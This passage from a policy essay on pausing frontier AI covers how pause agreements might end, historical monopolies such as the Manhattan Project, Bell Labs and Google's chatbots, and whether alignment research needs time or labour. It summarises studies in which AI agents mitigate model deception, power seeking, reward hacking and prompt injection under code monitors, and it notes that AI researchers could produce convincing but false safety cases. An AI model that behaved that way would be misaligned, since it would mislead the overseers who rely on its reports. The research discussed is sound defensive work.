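An agreement can also end on purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a relaxation condition, for raising the limit on training runs, from a termination condition, for ending the agreement. The international treaties Finke surveyed have rules for members that want to leave, but none includes a way for members to tell whether the treaty has achieved its aim.

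A fixed expiry date is simple and has many precedents, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to expand, which adds to the overhang. Alternatively, an expert council could judge whether AI had become safe enough, though governments may disagree with it. Governments could also end the agreement after a period without AI accidents, but anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause one.

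Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the notice is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider who starts building.

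Four months would not be enough for members who already had a large overhang. On Davidson's figures, a country that withdrew in 2033 could complete an explosion in two weeks, so inspectors would have to keep control of its chips throughout the notice period. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke prefers, would be more useful. If members had 10,000 times as much compute as the limit allowed, and the limit rose tenfold a year, they would take four years to reach full use, and they could stop if something went wrong.

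### When a failed pause is worse than no pause

A pause that fails is worse than no pause if the risk of catastrophe after the failure, *f*, is higher than the risk without any agreement, *r*. Alignment research done during the pause lowers *f*, but a faster intelligence explosion raises it. Davidson points out that the comparison depends heavily on *r*. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. If *r* is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the overhang could cause one that would not otherwise have happened.

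Whether to attempt an agreement also depends on the chance *p* that it fails and the risk *s* if it lasts. If *f* is the risk when it fails and *r* is the risk without an agreement, attempting one lowers the overall risk when *pf* + (1 − *p*)*s* is less than *r*. The table sets *p* to the treaties' 37% chance of failure within ten years. The risks in its first three columns are invented to show the pattern.

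| Risk without an agreement (*r*) | Risk if it lasts (*s*) | Risk if it fails (*f*) | Overall risk with the agreement | Highest chance of failure at which it still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 15% | 70% | 35% | 64% |
| 99% | 50% | 100% | 69% | 98% |

In all three rows a failed pause is worse than no pause, but attempting one is a mistake only in the first. Someone who puts the default risk at 10% should therefore care most about the overhang. If a chip freeze reduced *f* in the first row from 50% to 15% without changing *s*, the overall risk would fall to about 9%, slightly less than with no agreement.

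## What past holders of a technology monopoly did with their lead

The time an agreement gains, however long, reduces risk only if the people in charge use it for that purpose. A single international project would have a monopoly on frontier AI, and its managers could use their lead for safety or for something else. Earlier holders of a technological lead had the same choice. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T, provided most American telephone service until 1984. Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it.

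### The Manhattan Project after its rival had gone

Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but by the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany did not have one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon, left before Christmas, as he explains in *Leaving the Bomb Project*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

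According to CERN Courier, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, knew that Japan lacked the resources to make one, but few asked whether they should continue after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In the Manhattan Project's last months, the Army put rapid production first and kept up only a modest research effort, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The first test took place on 16 July, ten weeks after the surrender.

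The Manhattan Project slowed down only when the war ended, about eight months after it had become clear that Germany had no bomb. Its staff numbers and spending fell quickly after the autumn of 1945, according to Veterans Breakfast Club. This is not a clean test of what happens when a rival disappears, because the war with Japan gave the Army another reason to hurry. An AI project founded to beat a particular rival could also keep up its pace after the rival dropped out, if its members had come to want the AI for another reason.

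### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union was the only country likely to build an atomic bomb soon, and most American officials overestimated how long it would take. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, government science advisers | September 1944 | A lead of three or four years at most |
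| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
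| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least 4 years, and possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |

Bush and Conant's forecast, recorded in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, was almost exactly right if the lead is counted from the first American bomb. Vandenberg's first guess was too short, but within six months he had changed it to five years. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA repeated its estimate that the most probable date for one was mid-1953. The agency's director later said the error was only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive. That was true of the CIA's earliest possible date, but its most probable date was almost four years too late.

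The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, observes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviet Union would take longer to build a bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, and by 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

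The CIA did have indirect evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much was extracting uranium metal from ore, and Steury reports that it could have supported production of up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for a programme of that size.

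AI chips play a similar role in forecasts of how long an agreement could last. Plan A's assumption that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips resembles the confidence Groves drew from his 97% figure. Chip inspectors would have one advantage, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and keep production records, whereas nobody had a record of the uranium still in the ground.

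The United States also helped the Soviet Union catch up. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and to mark out what could be made public. He also wrongly believed the report would be of little use to the Soviets. He knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on the project, but Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it in his forecasts.

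Many forecasts also kept pushing back the date when the monopoly would end. Gordin writes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. To anyone who believed them, the end never seemed to get closer, so it was easy to put off using the time.

### Four years of atomic monopoly

The United States had very few nuclear weapons at the start of its monopoly. The Department of Energy (1993) counts 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235, but they follow a similar trend. Secrecy hid these numbers even from people who needed them. In January 1946, military planners assumed they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were.

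The main attempt to use the monopoly to reduce risk began in January 1946, when the Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee relied on a panel of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. Oppenheimer recalled in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* that the panel worked for two months. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own all uranium mines and carry out all work with military uses. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research.

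This authority is the closest historical precedent for a single international project. It would have done advanced research itself, because the Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that an agency that only enforced rules would not recognise a new threat. It would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's proposal to put American and Chinese data centres in third countries addresses the same danger.

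Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Under his version, violators would face swift punishment that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources as a first step, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries first destroy their bombs, within three months of a treaty. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

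Summerscales (2026) reports in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the original report. If so, Baruch's changes were a serious mistake, but Zaidi and Dafoe think even a better plan would probably have failed. Stalin committed fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Gromyko had reason to know, and his opinion fits the pace of the Soviet programme.

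Zaidi and Dafoe see two obstacles that better diplomacy could not have removed. Any agreement would have had to be carried out in stages, and each stage would have favoured one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. An agreement on AI would face both problems, because one country leads and each would want to inspect the other's data centres.

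American leaders were also too confident to try hard. Many thought the monopoly gave them power in other negotiations, and few feared an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead for many years. Nobody was clearly in charge of atomic policy either. In November 1945 Bush wrote that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". The scientists who cared most about international control spent much of 1946 arguing over who should run atomic energy at home.

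By the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope and was continuing the talks for propaganda. Its serious effort had lasted about six months, or about an eighth of the time the United States held its monopoly, and the country kept developing bombs throughout. No one made another attempt at disarmament in the UN commission. Some of the work survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which is a weaker version of the authority that the report proposed.

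The United States built up its nuclear stockpile quickly even while its monopoly made restraint safer, going from 13 weapons to 50 in 1948 alone. After the Soviet test ended the monopoly, the United States sped up. It decided to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, against the advice of Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers, and by 1952 it had 841 weapons.

### What the Bell System paid for and what it held back

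AT&T's telephone monopoly lasted for most of the twentieth century, and its managers didn't have to worry about a rival catching up. One argument for the monopoly, quoted in the forum thread *The very knowledge that it was possible to record a conversation* (2010), is that its high prices acted as a tax that paid for basic research. Bell Labs, the company's research laboratory, produced the transistor in 1947 and much else that took years to become useful. A single AI project could fund slow alignment research in the same way if its managers wanted to.

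But AT&T also decided which discoveries anyone could use. The engineer Clarence Hickman's first job at Bell Labs was to improve a machine that recorded sound on piano wire. The wire had to run at about six feet a second. Hickman used thin steel tape to reduce this to about nine inches a second, as he wrote in a letter that Brady published in *Clarence Hickman #2*. In the 1930s, he and his colleagues had a working telephone answering machine.

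AT&T then ordered the laboratory to stop all research into magnetic tape, according to Communications of the ACM. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* explains that executives feared people would stop regarding telephone calls as private if anyone could record them. The company also banned other firms' devices from its network, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Answering machines did not sell widely in the United States until the 1980s, about 50 years after Hickman's invention. The public learned of the suppression only in the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook, according to Gizmodo.

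A company with competitors could hardly have kept a popular product off the market for that long. This is good evidence that a monopolist can hold a technology back, as supporters of a single AI project want it to be able to do. AT&T's executives gave a public-interest reason for their decision, and secret recording can do real harm. But people who feared being recorded would also make fewer calls, so this caution protected AT&T's income. The managers of an AI monopoly would often face the opposite incentive, because a new model could bring in a great deal of money or power.

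AT&T's restraint also did not stop developers outside its monopoly. German engineers developed magnetic tape, which reached America as an import after the Second World War. Regulators weakened the company's control at home by letting customers connect other firms' equipment from 1968, and an antitrust settlement ended it by breaking up the Bell System in 1984.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

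Google led in conversational AI but never had a monopoly on language models. Its researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI and others then used it. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, engineer Daniel De Freitas started a chatbot called Meena as a side project, and he and his colleagues refined its answers for years while some employees worried about the risks.

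Google publicly described its chatbot Meena in early 2020, and the team wanted to release it to a limited audience, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying Meena did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article cited by 9to5Google (2023). Google also kept Meena's successor, LaMDA, inside the company. In July 2022, Google said LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews, according to Fortune (2022). It was responding to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it had dismissed, who claimed that LaMDA still gave racist answers.

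Google clearly used time for safety in the eleven reviews, but their number does not show what the reviewers changed. A Google spokesman gave "various reasons" for keeping the chatbot from wider release, and safety may not have been the only motive. Google earned most of its money from advertising beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could have threatened that income. Holding it back may therefore have cost Google little money, as caution did at AT&T.

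OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's leaders first warned staff of the "reputational risk" of moving too quickly, according to EncycloReader, but in January 2023 they told them to speed up work on a competitor. On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and gave it to selected outside testers. The announcement came 68 days after ChatGPT's release and about three years after Google described Meena, an earlier chatbot.

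Google probably accepted risks that it had refused before, rather than solving in ten weeks the problems that had kept its chatbots private for years. ChatGPT may also have shown Google's leaders that the public would tolerate an imperfect chatbot, which would be a legitimate reason to relax their standards. Even so, this is the clearest of the cases for seeing how competition affects restraint, because a new rival appeared while the company and its underlying model stayed the same.

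### The months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, the company tested the model, had people attack it, and improved the model and its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned" and consulted more than 50 experts. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers.

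Those percentages compare two different models, so they do not show how much the six months achieved. Comparing GPT-4 in August with GPT-4 in March would be better evidence. A sceptical forum post, *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, suggests that much of the time probably went on training that every model needs before customers can use it. Its guess, labelled as speculation, is that this training normally takes about a fifth of development time. OpenAI's main method was to have people rate the model's answers and then train it towards the better ones. This makes a model both more useful and less harmful, so nobody outside the company can say how many months it would have saved by ignoring safety.

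The training also used feedback from ChatGPT's users, which OpenAI could collect only because it had released a weaker model first. Google kept its chatbots private and learned much less from the public. This favours a coordinated slowdown that lets developers keep serving existing models to customers over any arrangement that also stops the use of those models.

OpenAI's restraint was also incomplete. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February and confirmed in March that it was already running on GPT-4. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Rivals took roughly another year to match the model, so OpenAI could have tested it for several more months and still been first, but it couldn't have known that at the time. By 2025, some outside evaluators were getting only days or weeks with OpenAI's new models.

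### Comparing the four holders

| Holder | Expected length of lead | Actual length | Use of the time to reduce risk | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually 5 to 20 years | 4 years | About six months of serious work on international control | Soviet bomb |
| Bell System | No expected end | Most of a century | Kept recorders off the telephone network, partly for privacy | Regulators and an antitrust case |
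| Google | No known forecast | Almost three years | Ethics reviews and no public release | ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | No known forecast | Seven months before release and about a year after | Testing and safety training | Rival models |

The American government and AT&T knew they had a monopoly, although the government badly misjudged how long it would last. Google and OpenAI had shorter leads and could not see what their rivals had in private, yet they devoted a larger share of their leads to safety work. This suggests that a secure lead is not enough to produce it.

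Whether anyone had a duty to use the time this way may explain the difference better. Google had reviewers and a written set of principles, which its leaders cited when they refused to release Meena. OpenAI had staff whose job was to test GPT-4 and make it safer. In Washington, by contrast, the State Department, Congress, the military and outside advisers competed for control of atomic policy, and the consultants who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report had no power to carry it out. Nobody at AT&T had to publicly justify the decision on magnetic tape.

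But Google's principles did not keep its chatbot private for long once ChatGPT appeared. A duty to use the time for safety may therefore work best when the holder also has a secure lead. None of the four holders had both a secure lead and a strong, enforceable duty, so their cases offer no direct evidence of how well the combination would work. The founders of a single international project would have to write such a duty into its rules without a proven example to follow.

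Four chosen cases cannot establish how often a monopolist uses its time well. They are famous partly because their leads ended dramatically or someone uncovered a secret, and a holder that quietly made a technology safer would attract less attention. Google and OpenAI are also not independent examples, since one ended the other's lead. Even if the four were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

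Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the atomic period is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so they put more weight on how officials reasoned than on what happened. They also note that governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI and can sell it widely. Another difference they list is that a country that can survive an attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, while there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being an advantage. Both differences would make it harder for an AI monopolist to hold back than it was for the United States in 1946.

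## Whether alignment research needs elapsed time or more researchers

A project that devoted its whole lead to safety would still gain little if more researchers could have done the same work during the race. A delay matters most for research that needs serial time because each step can't start until the previous one is finished.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that adding researchers cannot speed up the most important alignment research. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but adding more people won't solve any of them sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, a discovery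 that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few to solve the four problems, even if the discovery also completes all the divisible work.

Soares calls this a toy model. He expects long serial problems because of the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have reached general relativity without years of concentrated thought. He also thinks fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained on those concepts, can see what is wrong with them. If a field has to go through this three times, adding more people will not get it done in five years.

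His second essay, *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), is about whether adding researchers speeds up the work. If researchers "stacked", four times as many would finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares observes that a strong new researcher usually opens a new direction instead of speeding up somebody else's, so the field has more approaches but each takes as long as before.

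### Replies to Soares

Trying more approaches still raises the chance that one succeeds early. One reader of Soares suggested funding a hundred or a thousand small teams on the assumption that 1% of them would succeed. If the teams' chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one. But the extra teams add very little if they all start from the same mistaken concept.

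Parallel attempts also can't remove steps that every team has to take. Suppose each team needs ten years of unavoidable work plus a random, exponentially distributed amount that averages 15 years. On average, one team takes 25 years, the fastest of ten takes 11.5 years, and the fastest of a hundred still takes just over ten years.

Other readers objected that Soares draws his examples from theoretical work, which is unusually serial, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it did in wartime. Soares partly agrees. He thinks many people could observe the behaviour of existing models in parallel, and that with good enough tools, many researchers could study what an artificial mind is thinking. But he expects such engineering to be enough only after someone has worked out how alignment could be done in principle.

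The disagreement depends on whether alignment needs such a theory. Developers might instead get by with a collection of practical methods that keep near-human AI safe, then use that AI to develop methods for the next system. Alignment would then not require solving a 25-year problem, as long as the methods stayed ahead of capabilities. Soares's evidence against this is a handful of famous breakthroughs and his impressions of a field that had perhaps 300 technical researchers at the time. That is too few to show what a hundred times as many could do.

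### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer design shows how much depends on the serial share of the work. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from adding processors to a job that divides only partly. If a share *s* has to happen in sequence and *N* times as much labour does the rest,

speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies Amdahl's law to science. If AI did 40% of scientific work 90 times as fast, science as a whole would go only about 65% faster.

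If an alignment programme needs eight years with today's labour and is 30% serial, the serial part takes 2.4 years and the divisible part 5.6. With 100 times the labour, the divisible part shrinks to three weeks and the programme takes about 2.5 years. Doubling that labour saves another ten days, and no amount of labour brings the total below 2.4 years.

AI researchers might also get through the serial steps faster than people. If they did so five times as fast, those steps would take about 0.48 years and the programme just over half a year. The table gives the length of the programme in years for other serial shares:

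| Serial share | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour | 100 times the labour, serial part five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking steps. If half of the serial part is waiting for experiments that don't speed up, the 30% programme takes 1.5 years instead of half a year.

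Nobody has measured the serial share of alignment research, and it may change over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might do the most divisible tasks first, leaving tasks that are progressively harder to divide. Its estimates nevertheless assume that the pace of research grows with the ¾ power of research labour, without limit. A hundred times the labour would then make research 32 times as fast, compared with only 3.3 times under Amdahl's law with a 30% serial share.

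### A ceiling that better tools can raise

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes a different kind of limit. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, starts from the premise that doing the same research twice is almost worthless. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw input, such as researchers and computing power. The other is "parallelization technology", the means to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

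His example is a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

Suppose that today's tools can usefully coordinate 10,000 AI researchers. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 doubles the effective input, but going from 10,000 to a million adds nothing until somebody builds better tools. Amdahl's law treats the serial share as fixed, whereas Trammell's ceiling rises as coordination improves. What happens once AI does all AI research depends on how fast it rises:

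- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research inputs, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may be faster than today but does not keep accelerating.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because every copy can start with the same knowledge and share its experiment logs. But copies also share their biases. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This makes Soares's observation more hopeful, since researchers who each pursue their own approach are at least unlikely to all make the same mistake.

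The model has no measured value for the ceiling. To measure it, Trammell suggests giving increasing numbers of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and recording when additional agents start duplicating each other's work.

### Whether capability research has the same limits

Trammell's model is mainly about capability research, so the ceiling applies there too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list similar obstacles: additional researchers may duplicate one another's work, experiments need compute, some tasks are hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid that wait by improving an existing model after its main training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that progress can also slow as human researchers become the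 limiting factor in tasks that AI cannot do.

These obstacles may not be decisive. Chan and colleagues calculate from past data that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared. But the more the obstacles slow capability research, the less delay alignment needs.

Suppose the eight-year alignment programme competes with a capability programme that needs four years with today's labour. If AI gives both fields 100 times the labour, the alignment programme still takes 2.5 years.

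| Serial share of capability research | Years until the dangerous capability | Extra delay that alignment needs (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that slowing capability and alignment research equally does not help alignment finish first. If a chip shortage halved the pace of both programmes in the middle row, the shortfall would grow from 1.2 years to 2.5. To help, an agreement has to restrain capability research while alignment research continues.

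Whether alignment or capability research is more serial probably depends on the kind of alignment work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that capability researchers can usually train a model, measure it and adjust the training in quick succession. Alignment researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious harm. But they can iterate as quickly as capability researchers on failures that show up in ordinary tests.

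### What automated alignment researchers have done so far

The best evidence on whether AI can supply the labour comes from an August 2026 study done in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
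| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
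| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code for shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agents shared their results through a forum and built on each other's work.

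Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, depending on the failure. They also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

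Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for humans, but the human figure is an average over six people's ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

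In a test closer to real development, Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. These figures cover only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

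The study's second version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The study is good evidence that AI agents can take over much of the work on a failure that researchers already know how to measure, but it provides little evidence about the conceptual work that concerns Soares. The agents mostly refined published ideas, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy used one known technique. They did not have to decide what counts as a failure or find one that nobody had described. In two additional runs, a judge accepted only unusual methods. In a separate check of the models' behaviour, the winning method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

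The study also doesn't measure how well the work divides, because the main experiments always used five agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the agents closed 17% of the sycophancy gap instead of 23%. That result comes from a single run, but if it holds up, the forum is a small example of Trammell's parallelization technology.

In an earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues make the bolder suggestion that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Over five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the agents recovered 97% of the performance that the weak guidance would otherwise lose, compared with 23% for two human researchers. If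 a thousand agents had shared those hours, each would have had 48 minutes, but a single training run could take up to two hours. Many more agents could have tried more ideas, but they could not have learned from a long series of results in an afternoon.

Each of the nine agents began with a different suggestion. Without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, which supports Trammell's worry about identical copies. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from varying the starting ideas, so the effect may depend on the problem. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, they saw no significant improvement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success.

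### What limits each kind of alignment work

The need for elapsed time therefore varies a good deal within the field. A rough classification by the main limit looks like this:

| Kind of work | Main limit | What could help besides a delay |
|---|---|---|
| New theories of how AI systems come to pursue goals | Elapsed time | Independent teams, or AI that reasons faster |
| Tests of agents that work for days or weeks | Elapsed time | Short tests that predict the results of long ones |
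| Observing and cataloguing how existing models behave | Labour | More people or AI agents |
| Training away failures that researchers can measure | Compute | A larger share of chips for safety |
| Studying behaviour that only the strongest models show | Access to capable models | Earlier and deeper access for outsiders |
| Judging whether a model is safe, or supervising AI that outperforms people | Ability to check results | Better methods of checking |

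Where a shortage of labour limits alignment research, ending the race would give up a lot to get more of it. Governments could instead pay for more researchers or AI agents while development continued. Compute is similar, since requiring a minimum share of chips to go to alignment research would help with or without an agreement to end the race.

Adding researchers can't replace a delay when the tests themselves take a long time. In the study of ten failures, five agents made 150 attempts in total, or about 30 rounds each, and each round of training took half an hour. If each round had instead required watching an agent work for two weeks, 30 rounds would have taken 14 months. Chen and colleagues expect the more serious failures to need such long tests, and they worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

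Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, roughly estimates how much time a whole programme might need. In the paper's model, safety knowledge grows with the share of compute given to safety research, so extra chips do not speed it up unless that share rises. To meet a risk limit of about 1% a month, the developer in the main scenario must halve the danger almost six times, which takes about 17 months with all its compute on safety. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, longer than the 30 the scenario allows for all development, including a year's delay. The productivity figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

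A pause would give outside researchers time to catch up on studying the strongest existing model. But it would not help with behaviour that appears only in later models, which is one reason the timing of a pause matters.

### When nobody can check the answer

More labour may help least with work whose results people cannot reliably judge. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment research includes many of these. For example, researchers have to decide what a model's honesty in a test implies about its behaviour when the stakes are real.

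In most sciences, mistakes are exposed when later work fails, but in alignment that failure could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could therefore produce a convincing but false case that the next model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive. Training an agent on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

A larger body of research can also give false confidence. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption and are misleading only when it is wrong, the chance is 10%. AI agents with the same training are more likely than people to share assumptions, and reviewers would struggle to spot which of thousands of AI-written studies rely on the same one.

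*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on checking methods, such as testing ways to detect a model that is hiding its aims. Developers can sometimes plant a known flaw in a model and see whether a method finds it, which turns part of the problem into a well-defined task. But someone still has to judge whether a method that catches planted flaws would also catch natural ones in a more capable model. Hiring a thousand more researchers would not settle that question, and waiting a year would settle it only if someone used the time to find a better way to check.

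## At which capability level extra time is worth most

Suppose a project can delay dangerous AI by twelve months in total, because a rival would overtake it if it waited longer. It could stop today and study existing models, stop when AI is about to automate AI research, or continue to top-expert-level AI and spend the whole year at that level. It could also slow every stage somewhat without ever stopping.

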